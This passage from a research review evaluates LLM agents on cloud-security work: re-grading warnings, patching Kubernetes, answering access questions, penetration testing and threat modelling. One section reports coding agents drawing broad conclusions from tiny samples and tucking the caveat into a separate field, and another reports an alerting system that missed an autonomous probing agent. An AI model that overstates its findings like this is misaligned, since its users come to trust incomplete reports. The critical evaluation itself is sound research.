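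### The same warning in two places

Companies already run scanners on live systems and get thousands of warnings, so a useful reviewer must work out which ones matter. Goldberg and Engelberg (2026), in *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings*, had an agent re-grade 9,967 warnings that two commercial products had labelled "high" in eight companies' real environments. The researchers work for Sola Security, which built the agent. Sola also produced three other studies in this section, and all four test its own product.

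Across those environments, each of 599 scanner rules assigned the same severity every time it fired. The agent instead looked at what surrounded each flagged resource. A typical warning is about a firewall rule that opens an administrative port to anyone. If only internal load balancers use that rule, nobody on the internet can reach the port, and the agent lowers the warning to "medium". If a public server uses the rule and runs vulnerable software, the agent raises it to "critical".

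The agent lowered the ratings of 58.5% of the warnings, raised 16.6% and left the rest unchanged. For 62 of the 138 scanner rules, it raised some warnings' ratings and lowered others. In 49% of the re-graded cases that Goldberg and Engelberg could trace, the deciding fact was on something connected to the flagged resource (30%) or in another security product's data (19%). A scanner that reads one resource at a time would not have had those facts.

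To check the agent, the researchers re-read the facts behind its grades from the live systems. They confirmed 99.4% of those they could settle, or 82% if every unchecked case counts as an error. This check did not test the grades themselves. The agent may be right that a server sits behind an internal load balancer but wrong that the risk is therefore medium, and nobody compared its grades with an expert's or with later attacks. The agent's instructions also required more evidence for raising a warning than for lowering one, which must account for some of the imbalance.

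### Repairs that break the service

Fixing a configuration requires the same kind of context, because a fix can clear a scanner's warning and still stop the system from working. Suppose a scanner flags a service for having too many system privileges. The standard remedy is to remove them all, but if the service needs one of them to open its network port, it will no longer start, and everything that depends on it will fail too.

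Shaikh (2026), in *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?*, built a mock healthcare system on Kubernetes with 36 services and 31 planted misconfigurations. Fixing 25 of them properly requires a fact from the running system. The other six serve as a control because they can be fixed from the warning text alone. Each of four models wrote two fixes for every problem, one from the warning and the current settings, and one with added facts about the running system, such as which services call each other and which stored passwords each service may read.

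The added context raised the share of correct fixes from 11.1% to 78.0% on the 25 problems. The models got 23 of the 24 control problems right both with and without it, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the gain.

| Type of problem | Correct without context | Correct with context |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords built into the software | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Network rules | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
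| Passwords in plain settings | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| System privileges | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Storage | 0 of 7 | 5 of 8 |
| Access rights | 1 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Container and software-image policy | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Much of this gain follows from the experiment's design. For most of these problems, a fix counted as correct only if it contained an exact value, such as the name of a stored password, which a model without the context could only guess. An engineer would look the name up or ask, but the models had a single turn and no tools. The experiment is good evidence that models can use such facts when they have them, but weaker evidence about how well they reason about a network.

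Context also hurt performance on the policy problems. The four models got everything right until they saw the exact version of the software in use. Three of them then changed which software one service ran, when they should only have added a note to its settings.

In the access-rights row, models given the context often limited a role to the right kind of object but did not name the specific object the service needed. Shaikh classes this as a copying error rather than a failure of reasoning. That seems too generous, because a role without the name can read every stored password in its part of the system. Narrowing a role to what a service needs is the main judgement in managing access rights, and a model that understood this would be unlikely to omit the name.

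Shaikh works for Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring running systems, and declares no competing interests. The scoring program checked the text of each fix without applying it to the running system, so it may have rejected some broad fixes that would have worked.

### Questions about accounts

In large companies, access rights are spread over many products. One person may have a record in the personnel system, an account with a login provider and a role in Amazon's cloud, each under a different name. When that person leaves, a manager may ask which of those accounts still work.

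Sola's first benchmark, *Sola-Visibility-ISPM* (Engelberg, Koutsyi and colleagues, 2026), has 77 questions, each about one product, and uses a real company's data from Amazon's cloud (AWS), the login provider Okta and Google Workspace. The agent turns each question into database queries. Five security experts scored its answers 0, 0.5 or 1. The average score was 0.84, and 77% of answers were fully correct. Many of the questions restate rules from existing scanners, such as whether any access policy allows every action on every resource. A good score therefore means the agent can do roughly what a scanner does in response to plain-English questions.

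Yavin, Engelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Vendor Sola ISPM Benchmark*, made the task harder with 50 questions that each span two or more of eight products. They also varied what the agent knew in advance: nothing, the structure of the databases, a graph showing how records in different products connect, example queries, or all of these. The agent could always run queries to find things out for itself. These are the results with Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the four models.

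| Information supplied | Right overall verdict | Average answer score | Fully correct | Wholly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.58 | 44% | 28% |
| Database structure | 0.92 | 0.68 | 46% | 10% |
| Structure and graph | 0.94 | 0.73 | 50% | 4% |
| Structure and examples | 0.94 | 0.76 | 58% | 6% |
| Everything | 0.94 | 0.78 | 60% | 4% |

The verdict is the main conclusion, for example that some former employees still have access, and the full answer must also list those employees. Database structure alone was enough to get nearly all the verdicts right, and further context mainly improved the lists. Even with all the context supplied, 40% of the answers were incomplete or wrong, so an administrator relying on them could miss accounts that need closing. Verdicts may also be easier to guess, because many questions begin "Are there any", and in a large company the answer to most of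 those is probably yes.

In Yavin and colleagues' results, example queries helped at least as much as the graph with every model, and database structure helped Opus more than either. These results don't support their claim that the largest gains came from the graph, which is Sola's own technology. The paper also gives two different scores for GPT-5.5 with full context, 0.69 and 0.74, so small differences between models aren't very reliable.

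### Do LLM judges agree with experts?

Yavin and colleagues relied on two LLM judges for those scores. Engelberg and colleagues had used both LLM judges and experts, so their results show how far the two agree.

| Questions about | Number | Experts' average | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS settings | 39 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Google Workspace settings | 14 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Lists of accounts | 14 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
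| Okta settings | 10 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| All | 77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The judges' and experts' overall averages are almost the same, but only because the judges were too harsh on Google Workspace and too lenient on Okta. A tester who checked only these averages would have thought the judges were very accurate. On individual questions, however, the judges' score differed from the experts' by 0.26 on average, about a quarter of the scale. Engelberg and colleagues used the lower of the two judges' scores to be cautious, but the Okta scores were still too high.

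Shaw compared an LLM judge with three cloud-security engineers, who scored a sample of the benchmark's tasks, not the models' files. The comparison uses Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. If two markers agree on a share $p_o$ of cases and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The judge agreed with the engineers' consensus 94.4% of the time on whether a task contained invented details, but kappa was only 0.64. Chance alone would therefore have produced about 84% agreement, presumably because few tasks had invented details. On whether the architecture made sense, the judge gave exactly the same score as the engineers 27.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.18. Both percentages are consistent with a sample of just 18 tasks.

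Shaw concludes that LLM judges are usable for checking facts but unreliable for judging architecture. The engineers also hardly agreed with each other about architecture, scoring 0.21 on a related measure. On whether a task tested a meaningful security decision, they scored 0.06, barely better than chance. The engineers would need a clearer definition of a sound architecture before disagreement with them could count against the judge.

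### Forty stores out of five thousand

An agent that has to collect its own facts also has to find all of them, because only the full list correctly answers a question such as "which roles can read my stores?" *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) put 28 such questions to three systems. Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-6 Astra) had read-only access to a company's live Amazon cloud. Sola's product, with the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6, queried a map that Sola had already built of the same cloud.

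No complete answers existed to mark against, so the researchers pooled the claims that the three systems made. Each system's coverage is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, f_c\, g_c}{\sum_c w_c},$$

where the sums run over every claim in the pool, $w_c$ is the claim's importance for security, $f_c$ is how well the facts support it, and $g_c$ is 1 if the system made the claim and 0 if not. Sola's product scored 0.549, Claude Code 0.340 and Codex 0.281.

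This measure leaves out anything that all three systems missed. If a cloud has 100 equally important facts and one system finds 50 of them while another finds 30 of the same 50, they score 100% and 60%, although they actually found 50% and 30%. Each system's claims also help define the full list, which favours a system that reports a lot. Still, Sola's lead on 24 of the 28 questions is hard to attribute to a better model, since its model was the weakest of the three.

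Goldberg and colleagues also report that Claude Code cost about 18 times as much per question as Sola's product. That figure excludes the cost of building the map and the cost of the text each model read, which Sola did not record for its own product.

The most useful finding is a single wrong answer. Claude Code stated that the company's stores had no access policies of their own. It had sampled 40 of roughly 5,000 stores, and 65 of the others had policies that named everyone as a permitted reader. If the 40 had been a random sample, the chance of missing all 65 would have been

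$$\left(1 - \tfrac{65}{5000}\right)^{40} \approx 59\%.$$

A random sample of about 230 stores would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of the 65, but only a complete check could list them all. Claude Code did disclose its sample size, in a separate caveats field below the answer. Goldberg and colleagues saw the same behavior in Codex, though they didn't count how often either system did this.

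They blame limited budgets, but that explanation doesn't fit Codex very well. It could work for up to 15 minutes on each question but stopped after two and a half on average. At that average, at most four of its 28 runs can have reached the limit, so it usually ended its search without being forced to.

### Missing facts or poor reasoning?

Most failures in Shaikh's and Jouini's tests came from missing information, largely because the tests withheld something that nobody could have worked out. A low score in such a test reflects the prompt more than the model. Goldberg and colleagues' coding agents could look up almost anything they needed, but they failed because they gathered too little information and then claimed too much. Recognizing that 40 stores can't support a claim about 5,000 takes reasoning, but that kind of reasoning has little to do with cloud security.

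Models also make some errors when the prompt includes the relevant facts. The over-broad roles in Shaikh's test are the clearest example, and the incomplete lists of accounts in Yavin and colleagues' benchmark may be another. These errors concern who has access to what, so models are probably weak at judging access rights, and missing information in the prompts is not the only problem. The evidence comes from models that were already behind the leading models by late 2026.

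Existing benchmarks rarely separate these causes. ACSE-Eval gives the model all of a system's files at once, while in Wiz's cloud tasks the agent has to find everything itself. Testers could ask the same question about the same cloud under three conditions: with live access and a normal budget, with live access and ten times the budget, and with the complete inventory in a file. A model that improves with the larger budget was stopping too soon. One that improves only with the file can't find the facts by itself. One that still names the wrong roles when given the file doesn't understand the access rules.

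## Offensive and design tasks on the same models or systems

Few researchers have given the same models both attack and design-review tasks, or tried both methods on the same system, as a comparison of the two requires. The closest attempt is an exercise AISI described in July 2026, in which its staff used several leading models to look for weaknesses in the institute's own cloud platform.

### Three ways to test one cloud platform

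The two-week exercise used a staging copy of the platform, which ran on Amazon's cloud with the same defences as the live version but no real data. Staff assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access to one machine and wanted broader permissions, login details or other researchers' data.

For the source-code review, they asked a coding agent to examine the platform's private code as a security reviewer. Engineers define the platform in code, so the agent could presumably see how the parts fitted together, which makes this the closest of the three approaches to a design-level task. For autonomous probing, an agent started inside the staging copy with a researcher's access and tried to read information that should be off limits to researchers. In the human-guided approach, a security researcher steered a coding agent, approved each action and investigated the best leads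 by hand.

The code review produced the most reports that the models labelled "high" or "critical", and also the most noise. An experienced engineer found that many of the problems were less serious than the model had rated them, or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were deliberate trade-offs. For others, the code already had a protection elsewhere that the model hadn't checked for. This approach was the quickest to start but took the most human time overall, much of it from the most experienced engineers.

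Autonomous probing and human-guided testing both found a weakness in how the platform separated its users, which could have let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. The attack chained five independent steps, much like attacks in a cyber range. AISI's engineers could follow the path but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000.

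Probing also tested two alerting systems. A basic commercial one flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one detected some of it. Someone reviewing the design on paper could not have told that the basic system would miss the agent.

A single successful attack proves that the path existed and that a model could find it at that price, but not that attacking a system works better than reviewing it. AISI didn't name the models or publish counts of reports, real flaws or failed attempts, so nobody can calculate recall or precision for any approach. The exercise also had no control group, such as a human team given the same two weeks but no models. The engineers' view that routine review would have missed the path is plausible, but they formed it after seeing the attack.

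It is also unclear from the published account whether the code review missed the path entirely or reported one or two of the five steps as separate minor problems among other unimportant findings. The staff may also have used what they learned from one approach to guide another.

Part of the difference in noise comes from the methods, since a probing agent's bad ideas stay in the log, while engineers have to read through a reviewing agent's. A fairer comparison would use a reviewing agent that checks its own claims against the running system.

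### Four hundred findings in public code

Better-organised code review may also produce less noise. In June 2026, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* described how teams from nine UK government organisations used models for a month to search the government's public code for weaknesses. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some were critical, including one in the automated build process behind a key digital service. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

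Finding a new flaw cost more than £32, because some of the 407 flaws were already known and covered by other protections. The centre doesn't say how many. The £32 also excludes the time people spent checking the results.

One team passed each set of code through six agents in turn, each of which critically reviewed the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. AISI's code review had often lacked this kind of check. Another team ran ordinary scanners first, then had models combine the results into possible attack paths. The centre reports that models traced weaknesses from one service to another, which scanners can't do. This is close to design-level reasoning, but without error rates it is hard to say how well the models did it.

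The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concludes that "the model matters less than how it's used", and that many leading and near-leading models are about equally good at scanning code. Exploitation tests from the same period show larger differences, with Claude Mythos Preview far ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench. If both observations hold, leading models can differ widely in how well they exploit flaws even when they are similarly good at finding them, so an exploitation score would be a poor guide to which model to use for review. But the centre published no scores by model, so its claim about scanning rests on the teams' impressions.

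### Ten professionals on a live network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested models against people working without them, which neither government exercise did. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each to spend around ten hours looking for weaknesses in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. On the same network, they tested several existing agents and a new harness of their own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model launches sub-agents and a separate module checks findings before submission.

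The participants attacked real systems but handed in written findings, as a reviewer would, so false alarms were visible. Each valid finding $i$ earned points for its severity, $W_i$, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. It also earned points for technical complexity, based on how hard the flaw was to detect ($D_i$) and to exploit ($E_i$):

$$S = \sum_i (T_i + W_i), \qquad T_i = \begin{cases} D_i + E_i & \text{if exploited} \\ D_i - 0.2\,E_i & \text{if only confirmed.} \end{cases}$$

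A flaw with $D = 2$ and $E = 8$ therefore earned 10 complexity points if the tester exploited it, but 0.4 if the tester only showed it existed. Severity points were the same in both cases, but the formula still strongly favoured attackers over reviewers.

The table adds Cybench scores where they exist. CyAgent is a simple harness that researchers had already used on Cybench.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Total score | Cybench |
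|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | – |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | – |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | 48.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | – |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | – |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 | 35% |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 | 45.9% |

The better version of ARTEMIS placed second, outscoring nine of the ten professionals. One professional has 72 severity points in the paper's list of individual findings but only 64 in its results. The extra eight points would move that person from fourth place to third and narrow ARTEMIS's lead over third place to 1.4 points.

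GPT-5's Cybench scores in the two harnesses differ by only 2.7 percentage points, which fits 17 and 18 solved tasks out of 37, but on the live network it scored nearly three times as high in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent. In CyAgent, GPT-5 was well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench but slightly behind it on the network. Each set-up had only one run on the network, so the four-point gap there means little, but GPT-5 clearly did not keep its Cybench lead.

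Lin and colleagues also retested ARTEMIS on four flaws that people had found and it had missed. With hints, the GPT-5 version found each at least once. They infer that the agent's main difficulty was recognising a weakness, not exploiting it. The test covered only four flaws, with one attempt at each level of hint, so it can't establish this in general, but it is some of the most direct evidence that an agent can be better at one of these skills than the other. In one case, the agent reported a minor problem on a machine and moved on, missing a critical one there. The best professionals more often kept investigating the same machine.

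The ten professionals together found 49 different flaws, but no participant found more than 13. Dahiya and colleagues cite the study as showing that agents found 9 flaws and human testers found 49, but this compares one agent with all ten professionals combined. The professionals had a clearer advantage in accuracy, with about 97% of their submissions valid.

The often-quoted cost of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, is for the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS, which beat half the professionals. The version that beat nine of them cost $59 an hour. The test was also easier than a real attack, because the university's IT staff knew about it and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. Most professional tests last one to two weeks, so a ten-hour test probably understated what the professionals could do.

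### From recall to threat modelling

Another way to compare skills is to give the same models different tasks. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025) gave five models tasks at the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals from recall up to creating something new.

The models answered 266 multiple-choice questions at the "remember" level. At the next three levels, they explained security concepts, applied them and analysed problems. At "evaluate", they wrote threat models of 26 small web applications, and at "create", they completed five projects from a graduate course. The table gives the results as percentages of the available marks. For the three levels after "remember", it includes only the course questions.

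| Model | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyse | Evaluate | Create |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 86 | 90 | 95 | 94 | 93 | 87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82 | 92 | 96 | 87 | 81 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 69 | 89 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80 | 92 | 85 | 90 | 67 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 93 | 79 | 86 | 49 | 55 |

Siddiq and colleagues conclude that performance falls sharply on harder kinds of task. That is true of Llama and Qwen, the two small open models, but GPT-5-mini did better on threat models than on the quiz. Gemini's score rose from 69% to 87% when the researchers used a higher temperature. They also capped answers at 4,096 tokens for every model except GPT-5-mini, whose interface didn't allow it. Such a cap would do the most harm to long reports.

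Llama scored highest in the "understand" column but lowest on threat modelling, where it got barely half of GPT-5-mini's marks. Good results on short security-knowledge questions may therefore not carry over to threat modelling.

The threat-modelling marks are partly for form. A report earns points for an overview, a diagram, at least five properly documented threats and a consistent rating of each. None of the seven marking categories is specifically for naming the flaws planted in the application, although the graders had a list of them. Marking was also rather subjective. On samples of answers from the lower levels, agreement between two graders had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.41 and 0.42 before a senior colleague settled their disagreements.

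The researchers compiled 51 recurring misconceptions from the answers that earned 60% or less. Models invented types of attack, confused authentication with authorisation and misunderstood trust boundaries. Some claimed in their threat models that encrypting a site's traffic protects it against malicious scripts in its pages. The list doesn't show how common each error was, so it is more useful for writing new test questions than for judging a model.

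Many of the 51 resemble mistakes that students make. Others, such as inventing attacks, seem rarer in people, which mildly supports the argument that exams designed for humans can give misleading results when a model takes them. But the comparison relies on published lists of student errors, and no students answered these questions.

All five models are small or cheap versions, and three of them date from 2024. GPT-5-mini, one of the newest, already scored close to full marks on several levels, so the low scores in the table are very weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. None of the five had to attack anything in the study, so it provides no flag scores to compare with the threat models.

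### Attack plans from an architecture

In *Towards Leveraging LLMs to Generate Abstract Penetration Test Cases from Software Architecture*, Jafari, Sharma and colleagues (2026) connected offensive and design tasks but did not measure both. They gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro formal descriptions of three systems and asked for plans that a security tester could later follow. Each plan had to name a weakness, where an attacker might start and the part of the system at risk.

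One system was a factory machine whose logs an outside technician was allowed to read only after a breakdown. A good plan included the risk that the system might check the technician's role but not whether the machine had failed. Spotting this requires understanding the rule's purpose, which is rarely necessary for capturing a flag.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-5.2: correct / useful | Gemini 3 Pro: correct / useful |
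|---|---|---|
| None | 9 / 13 | 10 / 10 |
| One | 11 / 11 | 13 / 14 |
| Several | 11 / 12 | 6 / 10 |

Each figure is out of 15 plans. Practitioners marked a plan useful if it gave reasonable guidance, and in several settings more plans were useful than correct. A plan can direct a tester to the right part of a system and still misname a component. The results are rough, since they cover only five access-control weaknesses and GPT-5.2 helped with the marking. Nobody tried the plans on a working system, so it is unknown whether the useful ones would have led to a real flaw.

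### Do the two kinds of score rise together?

No published study appears to report a correlation, across models, between capture-the-flag scores and scores on design-level tasks. CyberArena does report a correlation, but it is between attacking a service and quickly repairing it. Developers' own tests seldom include design-level tasks. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, combines knowledge tests with capture-the-flag challenges and acknowledges that cloud systems are underrepresented.

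*Beyond Success Rate* comes closest to providing paired data. It ran models in the same harness on Cybench and on 31 questions about break-ins at a fictional company, which the agent answers by searching the company's security logs. This is defensive work, but it examines an attack that has already happened, not the design that allowed it. Five models had the same $2.10 limit per task on both tests and attempted at least two thirds of their Cybench runs.

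| Model | Cybench, all runs | Cybench, without refusals | Log investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 86% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 87% | 83.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 80% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 99% | 92.1% |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, then

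$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Across all runs, $\rho$ is −0.8, so the better attackers were mostly the worse investigators. Without the refusals, it is −0.3. Neither value means much with five models. If the two scores were unrelated, 8 of the 120 equally likely orders would still give −0.8 or lower. The log questions are also old and public, and some models could answer many of them without opening the logs. The table does show that a leading flag score doesn't guarantee a leading score on defensive work, and that the treatment of refusals can change the apparent relationship a great deal.

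Other comparisons would have to combine rankings from separate benchmarks, and differences in how the tests were run could easily outweigh any difference in skill. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, the audit of eight security benchmarks, found that one benchmark cut off every answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 starts by reasoning, so it returned nothing, and correcting the fault raised its score by 85.9 points. When the auditors used the same settings throughout, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Even within two pairs of tasks with very similar content, the rankings of the ten models had agreement of only 0.29 and 0.24, on a scale where 1 means the same order. A mismatch between a flag ranking and a threat-modelling ranking therefore doesn't prove that the skills differ.

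Dates cause the opposite problem, because newer models do better at nearly everything. Take four invented models:

| Model | Year | Flag score | Design score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 2024 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 2026 | 80 | 90 |
| D | 2026 | 90 | 80 |

The ordinary correlation between the two scores is 0.92. Yet in each year the better attacker is the worse reviewer, so anyone who used the flag score to choose between C and D for a design review would choose the wrong model. Mixing very weak and very strong models in a sample has a similar effect. The audit found that a single dimension accounted for 95% of the variation in scores across its 23 question-answering tasks, even though the models' ranking differed between some of those tasks.

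A sound comparison would therefore test models from about the same date on both kinds of task, in one harness. It would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and several models from one developer hardly count as independent.

Comparing results across flaws would be easier than comparing them across models. Siddiq and colleagues took their threat-modelling applications from a benchmark of 104 that the security company XBOW built to test its attack agents. Each application has a list of planted flaws. A tester could have one model write a threat model of each application and then, in a fresh session, attack the application. For each flaw, the tester would record whether the model had named it in the threat model and whether it had exploited it. This would give over a hundred pairs of results from a single model. If the model often exploited flaws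 that its threat models had left out, its flag score would be a poor predictor of how well it reviews designs.
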